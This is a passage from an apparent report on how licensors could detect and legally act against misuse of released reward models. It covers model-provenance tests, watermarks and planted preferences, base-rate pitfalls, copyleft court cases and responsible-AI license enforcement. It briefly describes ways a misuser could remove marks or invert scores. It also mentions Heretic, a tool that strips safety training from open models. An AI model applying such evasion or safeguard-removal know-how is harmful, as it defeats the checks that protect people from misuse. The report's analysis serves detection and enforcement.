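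Comparing weights is harder with reward models because so many share a base model. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 have related weights even if neither team copied the other. The licensor would have to subtract the Llama weights from both and compare what remains, or compare the small scoring layers. Developers usually start the scoring layer from random numbers, so a near-identical layer would be strong evidence of copying, but a misuser could replace it.

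An investigator who cannot access a model's weights can compare its behavior with that of its supposed parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sent the same random prompts to a suspect language model, its supposed parent and unrelated control models, then counted how often the suspect chose the same next word or word fragment as each of the others. They concluded that the suspect came from the parent only if it agreed with the parent significantly more often than with any control. For example, if a suspect agreed with its supposed parent on 460 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 310, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

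Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Between 90 and 95 percent of the links it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real ones. But they assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test, and they expect it to miss models after heavy retraining or after someone deliberately adds noise to the output. The test would also need adapting for conventional reward models, which produce scores instead of words. An investigator would have to compare those scores, using other reward models built on the same base model as controls.

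### Marks planted before release

A developer can also prepare evidence by hiding a watermark or fingerprint in the model. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) describes two main approaches. In the first, the developer writes a signature into the weights, and needs the suspected copy's weights to read it. In the second, the developer trains the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret trigger, and can check for that response by sending a query. In a reward model, the trigger could be an odd phrase that sharply raises the score.

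A trigger of this kind could expose a republished reward model or an online scoring service. But a misuser who finds a fixed trigger can filter it out, and if it leaks, others can fake a match. Further training can also weaken a mark. *Mark Your LLM* (2025), a paper on watermarks for detecting misuse of open models, considers both ordinary retraining and continued preference training, since anyone with the weights can do either.

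A watermark can weaken while a model is learning to produce it, before a misuser does anything. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes an attempt to train an open model to watermark its own text by imitating a watermarked teacher. Given one marked and one unmarked text, a detector ranked them correctly 99 percent of the time for the teacher but 84 percent for the student, before the researchers improved the method.

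None of these marks automatically carries over to a policy trained with the reward scores. The scores convey only the reward model's preferences, so any trace the model leaves in the policy must also be a preference.

### Traces in a trained policy

Reward models have recognizable preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) repeated the one-word test of ten leading open reward models with 54 variations on its questions. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical comparisons, the difference narrowed but often persisted.

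This bias identifies a family of base models, not a particular reward model. It would also be hard to distinguish from biases the policy got from its own base model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained policies with two base models, two sets of feedback and two training methods, and measured how the policies balanced honesty against kindness. The choice of base model appeared to have a more lasting effect than the feedback or the method. They used the same reward model in every run that needed one, so they did not test whether different reward models leave different traces.

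A licensor might instead check a policy for traces of the comparisons used to train the licensed reward model. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng et al., 2025) found that such data is easier to detect in policies trained directly on the comparisons than in policies trained by reinforcement learning. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning, so the traces a licensor needs to find would be harder to detect.

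#### Working back to the scores

An investigator can also estimate a reward model's scores from the behavior of a policy trained on it, using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a new scorer to tell a trained policy's answers from those of its starting model. The new scorer's scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with those of the original reward model.

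A licensor could compare a reconstructed scorer with its own reward model. A strong negative correlation might indicate score inversion. But Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different reward functions can produce the same policy. They designed the method to find flaws in training, not to identify a reward model. Good reward models agree on most answers, so a high correlation with one of them would not rule out the others. The investigator also needs the starting model, which a misuser may not disclose.

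#### Planting a preference

A developer could make the trace more distinctive by giving the reward model a harmless but unusual preference. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) tested a version of this at Google to see whether an outsider could catch an AI company training on customers' documents without permission. They put rare markers in some documents and gave better ratings to answers that responded to the markers with a distinctive pattern, such as a short row of emojis.

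The reward models learned the preference well, but only 17 to 23 percent of it reached the policies. Chen and colleagues trained 100 small policies for each of two tasks, half of them on the marked documents. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the test caught 67 percent of the violators on one task and 60 percent on the other. It also needed the policy's probabilities for individual words, which some online services don't reveal.

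This design would not work well for a released reward model. The policies' training prompts contained the markers, but a misuser would choose their own prompts, which would almost certainly not contain the secret marker. The planted preference therefore has to be about something that appears in ordinary answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, did this with four features, including the style of quotation marks and whether a geometry solution uses coordinates. They secretly registered a preferred option for each feature. A language model graded answers from 0 to 100. If an answer scored at least 60, the grader added 5 points for the preferred option and subtracted 5 for the other. The person training the policy saw only the final score.

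The policy formula shows why such small adjustments can produce a visible habit. Two equally good answers now differ by 10 points. With β at 10, this difference multiplies the odds of the preferred option by e^(10/10), or about 2.7, so a policy that had used each option half the time would use the preferred one 73 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because the training algorithm Li and colleagues used rescales the scores.

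To test a suspect model, the investigator asks it new questions, counts how often its correct answers follow the registered preferences, and subtracts the cases where they do the opposite. The investigator then compares the result with those from models trained without marked feedback. The test identified all eight marked policies and flagged none of 40 unrelated models. Ordinary further training did not remove the mark, but training aimed at removing it cut the effect in the larger policy from about 15 percentage points to 1.8.

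These are the most encouraging results so far, but they come from a grader that its provider keeps private. The mark is in the grader's instructions, so someone who downloads a model can remove it by writing their own instructions. Li and colleagues leave building the mark into the grader's weights to future work. Even then, a misuser with the weights could score pairs of answers that differ in one feature, find out which features the model favors, and train that preference away.

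Score inversion would also make the mark harder to detect. It reverses the planted preference, so the investigator would have to look for the opposite habit as well. And since the mark affects only answers that score at least 60, a policy trained toward the lowest scores might barely learn it. Preference inversion could erase the mark along with the reward model's other preferences. Nobody appears to have shown that any method can identify the released reward model behind a policy, let alone one that a misuser has reversed or retrained.

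### Why most flags would be false

Misuse is probably rare, so even a much better test would produce mostly false positives when run on a large collection of models. Suppose a test catches 95 percent of misuses and wrongly flags 1 percent of other models. If a licensor ran it on 100,000 public models, 50 of which were misuses, it would correctly flag about 48 models and wrongly flag about 1,000, so fewer than one in twenty flags would be correct.

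The table compares this with the better of the two results from Chen and colleagues, and with using the hypothetical test twice.

| Test | Misuses flagged | Innocent models flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, 1% false alarms | 48 | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| Catches 67%, 10% false alarms, as in Chen and colleagues | 34 | 9,995 | 0.3% |
| First test plus a second, independent one that is equally accurate | 45 | 10 | 82% |

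In the Google experiment, 87 percent of the flags were correct, but half of the policies were violators. The 90 to 95 percent that Nikolić and colleagues report also depends on how many real links their collection contained. Neither figure would apply to a search for a few misuses among many thousands of models.

The last row is optimistic because two tests often make the same mistakes, for example when an innocent model shares a base model with a guilty one. Establishing a false-alarm rate as low as 1 percent also takes a lot of data. A test that wrongly flags 7 percent of innocent models would have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 40 unrelated models that Li and colleagues used.

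The example also assumes that the test can detect misuse. The methods above can at best show where a model came from, so they would also flag every developer who used the reward model legitimately. Someone would still have to check whether each flagged model is harmful and whether its developer intended the harm. Small teams would struggle to do this for a thousand models. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) calls for better tracking tools partly for this reason.

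A licensor would do better to start with a harmful model and then investigate its origin. If a victim's complaint and other evidence suggest a 50 percent chance that a particular model resulted from misuse, a positive result from the first test raises that probability to about 99 percent.

### How license terms get lost

A missing license is too common to be a useful warning sign of misuse. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to software on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 136,375 software projects by searching for the models' names and checking that the code actually ran them. In 35.5 percent of the links between a model and a project, the project's license conflicted with the model's. Most of these projects had replaced an AI license containing use restrictions with a permissive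 one. Only 0.4 percent of the projects that used a model under a use-restricted AI license kept that type of license.

The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on how one reads the licenses. The same links had a conflict rate of 3.2 percent under the European Commission's compatibility rules and 1.1 percent under those from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues consider their own rules more accurate because the older ones leave out the duty to pass on use restrictions. But many projects contain only code that downloads the model when it runs. A permissive license on that code does not necessarily extend to the model, so the true rate of breaches may be well below 35.5 percent.

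*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) likewise reports license conflicts in 35,726 cases, or 52 percent of those it examined, in software built with language models. Neither study covered reward models specifically. If conflicts are as common with reward model licenses, a licensor who searched for missing terms would mostly find careless developers.

Searching for a reward model's name, as Jewitt and colleagues did, is still an easy way to find people who use it openly, but it misses anyone who renames the file or keeps the training code private.

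### Sign-up records and download gates

A download gate requires people to log in, give contact details and accept the license before they receive the weights. It keeps some people out and records who accepted which version of the terms and when. That record helps prove a contract and may help identify someone who uses a pseudonym. In the United States, a licensor who sues an unknown person can ask the court to order a hosting site to disclose details of the account that uploaded a harmful policy, then look for the same email address in the sign-up records.

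The records do not show what anyone did with the model. An address may be fake, and the records will not include someone who got the weights from a friend or a re-uploaded copy. There may also be too many records to narrow down the suspects, since even a fairly ordinary reward model can get tens of thousands of downloads a month, nearly all presumably harmless.

A developer could make the records more useful by putting a different watermark in each person's copy. If an altered copy of the reward model appeared online and its watermark had survived, the developer could trace it to one account. The account's owner could still say that someone else had obtained the file, and two users who compared their copies might find the watermarks and remove them. If the misuser published only a policy trained with the reward model, the watermark would help only if the model's scores had carried it into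 the policy.

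## What courts have enforced in copyleft cases

People who argue that open licenses have legal force usually cite copyleft, whose court cases go back more than twenty years. Most of the cases concern the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, the operating system inside many routers, phones and televisions. A company that sells a device containing GPL software must give buyers the source code or offer to supply it. Courts have enforced this duty several times, but mostly under conditions that private misuse of a reward model would not meet.

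### The first German rulings

Harald Welte, a German programmer who helped lead the work on Netfilter, the Linux firewall code, won the first important cases. Netfilter now runs in over 15 billion computers (Rijo, 2026, *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award*). Sitecom sold wireless routers that contained Netfilter but supplied neither the source code nor the license text. In April 2004, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction that barred Sitecom from distributing the code unless it complied with the license, and the court confirmed the order in May.

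The court reasoned that Sitecom was infringing Welte's copyright whether or not the GPL was valid, because Sitecom had either lost its permission by breaking the license's terms or never had permission at all. This reasoning applies only when copyright protects the work, which is doubtful for a reward model's weights.

In 2005 Welte obtained another injunction in Munich, against the security company Fortinet. His enforcement project accused Fortinet of encrypting its software to hide the Linux code inside. Encryption made the breach harder to find, but every customer had a copy that an investigator could examine.

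In 2006, a Frankfurt court ordered D-Link to pay Welte's costs for a test purchase, a technical investigation and lawyers in a GPL dispute. Welte had bought a D-Link storage device, taken its software apart and found Linux. D-Link promised to stop the violation but refused to pay his expenses, arguing that the GPL did not bind it. The ruling is a useful precedent for small licensors because it lets them recover the cost of proving a breach.

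### Proving who wrote what

Christoph Hellwig, another Linux developer, brought a harder case in 2015, when he sued the software company VMware in Hamburg. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US nonprofit that supports free software projects and enforces their licenses, helped fund the suit. VMware sold a product that lets one server run several virtual computers. Hellwig argued that VMware had combined Linux code with its own closed code so tightly that the GPL covered the whole.

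The court dismissed the case in 2016 because Hellwig had not shown exactly which parts of the code he had written and how VMware had used them. An appeals court agreed in February 2019. Neither court decided whether VMware's own code was a work based on Linux. VMware nevertheless said it would remove the disputed component from later versions.

A reward model's developer would have less trouble showing who made the model, because one team usually trains it. But a policy trained with reward scores raises a question similar to the one the Hamburg courts left open. The policy is the harder case because it contains no part of the reward model, whereas VMware shipped Linux code alongside its own.

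The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, avoided the difficulty because the copying was more obvious. The German company ChessBase sold Fat Fritz 2, which was largely Stockfish with a different neural network for judging positions. The Stockfish team told ChessBase that its repeated violations had ended its license, and two of the main developers, Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, sued in Munich in July 2021. In a November 2022 settlement, ChessBase agreed to stop distributing Stockfish for a year and to appoint someone to oversee its compliance with free software licenses.

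No court therefore had to decide whether a program's copyleft terms also cover a neural network distributed with it. Even a ruling for Stockfish's developers would have given little guidance about a policy trained with a reward model, since ChessBase was selling the developers' own code.

### Plaintiffs who also sell the software

Some developers offer the same program free under a copyleft license and for a fee under a commercial one. The commercial price helps them prove in court how much money they lost.

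Artifex, a US company, offers Ghostscript, a program that processes documents for printing and display, under either the GPL or a paid commercial license. Hancom, a South Korean maker of office software, built Ghostscript into its products without buying a license or publishing its source code. Artifex sued in California in December 2016 for breach of contract and copyright infringement. Hancom had stated publicly that it used Ghostscript under the GPL, and in April 2017 the judge found that Artifex could rely on this statement to argue that the two companies had a contract. She later ruled that a jury could consider the price of a commercial license when calculating damages. The companies settled in December 2017, before trial.

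The French cooperative Entr'ouvert took far longer to win. It wrote Lasso, a library that lets people log in to several websites with one identity, and the telecommunications company Orange used it in a system for a French government portal. Entr'ouvert sued in 2011, and the lower courts held that it could claim only breach of contract. France's highest civil court rejected that view in October 2022. In February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal found copyright infringement and ordered Orange to pay damages that included €500,000 for economic loss and €150,000 for moral harm.

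Neo4j v. PureThink is closer to the situation of a developer who restricts how people use a model. Neo4j, a database company, released its enterprise software under the Affero GPL, a copyleft license that also covers software offered over a network. Neo4j added the Commons Clause, which forbids selling the software. The Affero GPL lets recipients remove any "further restriction" added to it. PureThink, a former Neo4j reseller, and its partners removed the clause and distributed the software as no longer subject to it.

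The trial judge in California ruled that recipients could not remove a restriction that Neo4j, the software's owner, had added to the license. In July 2024 he awarded Neo4j $597,000. PureThink's founder appealed, and the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the original license, opposed the judge's reading of it.

The Neo4j decision is probably the most helpful one for a developer who wants to add a ban on harmful training to a standard open license. It suggests a court may enforce the added restriction even if the standard text seems to allow its removal. But Neo4j was protecting sales of copyrighted software, and PureThink advertised its version openly, so the judge did not have to deal with doubtful ownership or a hidden breach.

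### A television buyer sues Vizio

Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio will test whether someone who only bought a product can enforce the GPL. Copyright holders brought all the earlier US cases over the version of the GPL at issue, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance* (2026). The Conservancy argues that Vizio's contract with the developers of Linux also gives buyers of its televisions a right to the source code.

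*The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, by Gingerich, the Conservancy's director of compliance, dates the first report about Vizio to 2012. After further reports, the Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found Linux on it, but no source code or offer to supply any. The Conservancy wrote to Vizio that August.

PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* reports, from the court papers, that Vizio then sent six versions of the code, starting in January 2019. According to the Conservancy, none would fully compile into a working program. Vizio sent its last message in January 2020 and did not answer six follow-up messages. The Conservancy bought three newer TV models in July 2021, found no source code with those either, and sued in October.

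In the evidence the Conservancy has gathered, Gingerich lists eight pieces of the television's Linux system for which Vizio supplied no source code, although most carry a GPL label. Some of the files Vizio did supply are marked confidential. Its build instructions take several hours to run and produce over a million files, with no explanation of how to use them. Samsung, by contrast, explained how to build the software for one of its televisions, copy it to a USB stick and install it.

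#### Whether a buyer can sue

Vizio moved the case to federal court and argued that copyright law displaced the contract claim. In May 2022 Judge Josephine Staton sent it back to state court. She reasoned that copyright law does not give anyone a right to receive source code, so the Conservancy was enforcing an additional promise. She also classified the duty to supply the code as a covenant, unlike the terms in *Jacobsen*.

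That reasoning could help a reward model's developer. Copyright law doesn't prohibit training harmful policies either, so a court could treat a license's ban on it as an additional promise and let a contract claim proceed.

California allows an outsider to enforce a contract if the outsider would benefit from it, providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and the lawsuit fits the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio pointed out that the Free Software Foundation and a leader of the Conservancy had publicly said that only copyright holders could enforce the GPL. But the license does not expressly exclude buyers, and in December 2023 Judge Sandy Leal refused to dismiss the case.

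A person harassed by a policy trained with a reward model might make the same argument, claiming that the license forbade harassment for their benefit. Their claim looks weaker than the Conservancy's because the GPL requires some distributors to offer "any third party" a copy of the source code, while a general ban on harassment does not entitle anyone in particular to receive anything. Mitchell's proposal to let victims enforce the restrictions would strengthen their claim.

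#### The rulings of December 2025 and February 2026

The Conservancy briefly appeared to be winning on a simpler argument. Vizio's on-screen menu offered source code to people who asked, and a Conservancy employee had asked. On December 4, 2025, Leal tentatively ruled that this exchange had created a direct contract, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). Leal also tentatively rejected the argument about outsiders' rights, mainly on procedural grounds.

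On December 23, Leal ruled for Vizio on a different question in Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). The GPL defines source code to include "the scripts used to control compilation and installation". Leal held that this wording does not oblige Vizio to let people reinstall altered software while keeping the television working. Vizio has to supply code that people can revise and use elsewhere, but Leal found no promise that its televisions would accept the revised code and continue to work. The license could easily have included such a promise, and Leal refused to read one into it.

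The two sides disagree about how much the ruling decided. Software Freedom Conservancy replied in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it had never expected Vizio's own television app to keep working after an owner replaced the system. It still wants the scripts that install the copyleft software. DLA Piper takes the ruling to mean that companies apparently have no duty under this version of the GPL to allow reinstallation at all. The later GPL version 3 expressly requires installation information for many consumer devices.

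The ruling suggests that it is risky to rely on a license's general purpose to fill a gap in its text. A licensor who argued that a guardrail clause implicitly covers score inversion would be asking a court for much the same generous reading that Leal refused.

On February 17, 2026, Leal sent the remaining claims to trial. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, the evidence conflicted on what the license's authors had intended for buyers. The parties also disputed the facts of the direct request, including who made it and when. The tentative ruling in the Conservancy's favor had therefore not become final.

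The Conservancy also has to prove that the breach harmed it. It is asking for specific performance, an order that Vizio do what it promised. It is not seeking money, partly to make clear to the judge that no payment would replace the code.

#### The trial that keeps moving

The court once planned to start the Vizio trial on July 22, 2024. After a hearing that June, the Conservancy changed the expected date to later in the year (Gingerich, 2024, *Update Vizio trial date per today's hearing*). By August 2025 the date was September 22, and Orange County Superior Court then moved it to October 6. The next date was January 12, 2026. Four days before it, Leal postponed the final hearing and took the trial off the calendar because an older case needed more time for its own jury trial, according to Kühn (2026) in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*.

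As of May 2026, the trial was scheduled to begin on August 10. The Software Freedom Conservancy has since changed the date on its case page to "late 2026" and still lists the case as ongoing, so the August trial apparently did not happen. There seems to have been no verdict by early December, more than five years after the lawsuit began and eight years after the first letter to Vizio.

Even the preparation has been expensive. By early 2026 the court's file held 710 entries, and Vizio's lawyers had questioned Gingerich for ten hours. Few developers who give away a reward model would have the staff or money for a comparable lawsuit, especially against a defendant as large as Vizio, which Walmart bought in 2024.

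A German buyer, Sebastian Steck, got results sooner. With funding from the Conservancy, he sued the router maker AVM over missing code covered by the Lesser GPL, a related license for software libraries. According to Gingerich, Steck received the complete source code about two or three years after the violation came to light.

### A lawsuit about training on open code

The cases so far concern software that a company copied into a product. A case closer to reward models began in November 2022, when a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over the use of their public code to train Copilot, an AI tool that writes software.

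The plaintiffs' main argument on appeal was that the companies had violated a US law against removing copyright information, such as an author's name or license notice, from a work, not that they had broken a copyleft license. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that the trial judge dismissed several of the plaintiffs' other claims in May 2023. The judge dismissed the claims about copyright information in 2024. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, the question on appeal was whether the law applies only when the copy is identical to the original.

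The identity requirement matters because an AI model rarely repeats a whole program exactly. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges questioned where to draw the line at the February 2026 hearing. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal. It found that the programmers had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue a theory about the code that went into the model, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*.

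A ruling about notice does not settle whether training on copyleft code without its notices is lawful. The appeal also did not cover the programmers' separate claim that the companies had breached the open-source licenses. It is therefore still undecided whether a trained model is a work based on its training code and whether a license can forbid the training.

The programmers also had the advantage that GitHub had openly said it trained Copilot on public code, so the dispute was mainly about the law rather than about how Copilot was trained. A reward model's developer might not have such an admission.

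### What the successful cases have in common

The table gives the time from the start of each lawsuit to its result, except for the AVM case, where the time is counted from the discovery of the violation.

| Case | Basis of the claim | Where the breach appeared | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welte v. Sitecom | Copyright | Routers on sale | Injunction | About 2 months |
| Welte v. D-Link | Copyright | Storage device on sale | Payment of costs | Under a year |
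| Hellwig v. VMware | Copyright | Server software on sale | Dismissed | About 4 years |
| Artifex v. Hancom | Contract and copyright | Office software on sale | Settlement | About 1 year |
| Stockfish v. ChessBase | Copyright | Chess programs on sale | Settlement and a one-year halt | 16 months |
| Entr'ouvert v. Orange | Copyright, after a dispute over contract | System supplied to a government | Damages | Nearly 13 years |
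| Neo4j v. PureThink | Mainly trademark, false advertising and removal of license terms | Rival version offered openly | $597,000, then an appeal | Nearly 6 years |
| Steck v. AVM | Buyer's right to source code | Router on sale | Source code supplied | 2 to 3 years |
| Conservancy v. Vizio | Contract, as a buyer | Televisions on sale | No verdict yet | Over 5 years |
| Programmers v. GitHub | Removal of copyright information | Coding tool offered to the public | Dismissal upheld | Nearly 4 years |

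All the defendants were companies, or people running one. They had known addresses, and a court could stop their sales or make them pay. This is not always enough. In 2010 a New York court ordered Westinghouse Digital Electronics, a television seller that had stopped defending itself, to pay $90,000 for violating the GPL, but the company had already given up its assets to pay creditors. A pseudonymous person who trains a harmful policy might have no assets to begin with.

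Welte and the Conservancy could also detect breaches by buying devices in shops and inspecting them. Private training leaves no such product to inspect, so only a republished reward model could be checked in the way the routers and televisions were.

Companies usually lost little by complying. A router maker can publish its Linux code and continue to sell the router. Vizio may be an exception. Gingerich does not know why it resists, but suggests that it may want to keep control over the software that tracks what people watch, or may lack some of its suppliers' code. Vizio made a gross profit of nearly $300 million from advertising and data sales in 2022, compared with $15 million from hardware.

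Someone who wants to train a harmful policy cannot comply by publishing a file and then continue as before, because the training itself breaches the license.

The winning plaintiffs had a right that the court recognized, usually a copyright. Hellwig lost because he could not prove the extent of his copyright. A reward model's developer would probably have to rely on contract rather than copyright. If the Conservancy wins, more people may be able to enforce some license terms in California, but they would still need to find a defendant who had accepted those terms.

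The copyleft cases therefore support enforcing a duty to keep notices or pass on restrictions when a company redistributes a reward model, but they offer very little support for enforcing a ban on private uses of the model. The GPL contains no such ban, since its main duties begin only when people distribute the software.

### Compliance without a lawsuit

Court cases show only a small part of what copyleft has achieved. Open-source disputes rarely reach a judge because advocacy groups usually resolve them with the company, according to the National Law Review. In 2003, for example, Linksys published the Linux code from its home router after developers complained. Volunteers used that code to start OpenWrt, replacement router software that now runs on many brands. The Software Freedom Conservancy cites OpenWrt as evidence that buyers benefit when companies follow the GPL.

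Companies may also comply because their lawyers tell them to. After the Vizio rulings, Baker Botts and DLA Piper advised clients to keep track of the open-source software in their products, although Vizio had won the narrower point and the main question was still open. Publicity also adds pressure. The Conservancy launched the lawsuit with an extensive press kit, and LWN noted that one of its goals was to teach users about their rights.

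This informal success is harder to measure than a judgment, and it may not last. Gingerich praised Samsung's instructions for one television, but other people's checks of newer Samsung models suggested to him that those do not comply. Without repeated checks, a company can satisfy the license once and later neglect it.

This enforcement record also took a long time to build. Version 2 of the GPL appeared in 1991, and the Munich ruling in Welte's first case came 13 years later. In between, programmers learned to recognize violations, and groups formed to collect reports and negotiate. After 35 years, US courts still haven't settled whether an ordinary buyer can sue under the license. People have published reward models for only a few years, so the lack of a comparable record is weak evidence that their licenses will never work. More time could bring better wording and more experienced enforcers,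 but it would not make private training visible.

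## The enforcement record of responsible AI licenses

Supporters proposed licenses with behavioral-use clauses in 2018, 27 years after version 2 of the GPL appeared. Tens of thousands of models now carry such clauses, but no court is known to have enforced one. Takedown requests and warning letters are the closest to enforcement so far. Courts have acted against people who misused AI, but under other laws.

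### The founders' argument

Contractor and McDuff, two founders of the movement, and their colleagues set out the case for responsible AI licenses in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022). Companies and institutions had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI that nobody could enforce, and new laws take years. A developer can attach a license at once and fit it to the weaknesses of a particular model. Licensing also offers an alternative to withholding a model, as OpenAI at first did with the full version of GPT-2.

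One of their examples is a model that captions photographs. It does poorly in low light and always produces a caption, even for objects that weren't in its training data. They suggest a clause against using it to identify things for visually impaired people, since a wrong description could endanger someone.

The second part of the argument is deterrence. Companies have lawyers who review the license of every tool, so Contractor and colleagues expect companies to obey use restrictions to avoid an expensive lawsuit. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) adds that the restrictions deter companies even if licensors do not enforce them aggressively.

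Supporters also hope that licenses will change what developers consider acceptable. In an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people involved in BigScience's OpenRAIL-M call a license "a carrier of norms" from the licensor to the public. This effect does not depend on court enforcement, but it is hard to measure.

Contractor and colleagues write that "licenses are only useful if they are enforced," and they doubt that an independent developer could enforce one against a large corporation. They propose that developers publish lists of violations and recruit volunteer lawyers to pursue repeat offenders together. Their sample license would let the licensor post a notice of a violation on its website for a year and warn the people affected. Posting a notice is much cheaper than suing, but it works only against violators who care about their reputation.

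No group seems to enforce these licenses the way the Software Freedom Conservancy enforces copyleft licenses. The RAIL initiative states that it provides no legal services and gives no warranties on its sample licenses. A small team that releases a reward model under one of these licenses would have to find and pay its own lawyers to enforce it.

### More models, but a smaller share

McDuff and colleagues found 209 model repositories under RAIL licenses in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. Another 3,566 used Meta's Llama 2 license, which also has behavioral-use clauses.

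The next count is from May 2025. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a license. It reports RAIL licenses on 12.1 percent and ordinary open-source licenses on 61.5 percent. These appear to be percentages of the licensed models only, which would put the RAIL total at about 79,000. Slides by AI-MAT-RG give a similar figure of 77,022 models under OpenRAIL-family licenses in June 2025.

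The number of RAIL models nearly doubled in about sixteen months, while their share of licensed models fell from 24 percent to about 12 percent. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the number but not of the share.

Some developers have switched between restrictive and permissive licenses. According to the same study, Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL license to an open-source one and then back. DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions but put the later R1 under the MIT license. Meta has since joined Google and NVIDIA in releasing an open model, Muse Glimmer, on permissive terms. In a September post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed its "clean Apache 2.0 license".

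The 2025 study also shows which harms developers have in mind. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that assembles a license from 10 fixed clauses and 15 optional ones, and people used it to create 308 licenses in 14 months. Users most often chose clauses about deception, lawbreaking and malware. They least often chose those about a risk of death or bodily harm, though Puri and Prakash's inverted reward models favored text that poses such a risk. McDuff and colleagues think users probably passed over these clauses because it is hard to imagine a text generator causing death or injury.

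### No known court case

A search of news reports, law-firm commentary and academic studies of AI licensing up to early December 2026 found no lawsuit, settlement or court order, in any country, based on a behavioral-use clause in an open model's license. McDuff and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that nobody had tested these clauses in court. The search may have missed some enforcement because most of the sources are in English, and because private warnings, confidential settlements and licenses terminated by email would leave no public trace.

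The lack of reported enforcement could mean that people obey the licenses, that licensors cannot find violations, or that they find them and do nothing. Licensors have good reasons not to sue. If a court shared Henderson and Lemley's doubts about copyright in weights, its ruling could weaken the license on every other model the licensor has released. A developer who gives a reward model away would take that risk for little or no money.

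Copyleft licenses have also produced few court judgments, but there is other evidence of enforcement, such as the router code that Linksys published after complaints. There is very little such evidence for behavioral-use clauses.

### Meta's takedown notice of 2023

In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them. The weights leaked within weeks. On March 20, a representative of Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice against llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model. GitHub (2023) applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed to the same extent as the original.

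Meta relied on copyright rather than a use restriction. In its notice, Meta described itself as the owner of the copyright or other exclusive rights in the material. The notice would have applied equally to someone who wanted to use LLaMA for cancer research.

Under US law, a website avoids liability for its users' copyright infringement if it removes material promptly after a proper notice. The person who uploaded the material can object, and the website then normally restores it within 10 to 14 business days unless the sender of the notice goes to court. A doubtful copyright claim can therefore keep material offline as long as nobody contests it. Meta gave up on its notices after people began contesting them.

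The developer of a reward model could try the same procedure against a tampered copy. It would be much harder to justify against a policy trained with the reward model's scores, because the policy is not a copy of the reward model. A sender who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for damages.

### Meta's letter to Heretic

A more recent episode, involving a free program called Heretic, comes closer to enforcement against misuse. Heretic removes the safety training from open language models so that they answer requests they would otherwise refuse. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes how quickly such tools work.

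In May 2026, the Heretic project announced that it had received a legal notice on Meta's behalf. It removed every Llama derivative from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* and AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

It is unclear which rule Meta invoked. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that the specific claims are not public and guesses that they concern the Llama license. Meta may have cited its use policy, which for Llama 3.2 forbids circumventing safety measures. It may equally have objected to a missing license text or to the models' names, or relied on copyright alone. All three reports seem to depend on the project's announcement. The episode is good evidence that a letter can make a cooperative project delete files, but not that a behavioral-use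 clause was the reason for the deletion.

The letter had a limited effect. Techyon reports that the project set up a mirror of its software in Germany, planned others, and began working on ways to keep its models available without relying on a single provider. People can still run the program on their own copies of Llama. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 analysis of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories, found a growing number of models adapted to bypass safeguards.

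Meta could send a similar letter to someone who republished an inverted version of one of Skywork's Llama-based reward models. This might interrupt a supply-chain attack, since the attacker needs a public page where others can download the model. Skywork's Qwen-based models contain nothing of Meta's, so Meta would have no claim over them.

### A military use of Llama

The best-known apparent breach of a use restriction is ChatBIT, a model intended for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built it by adapting an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters.

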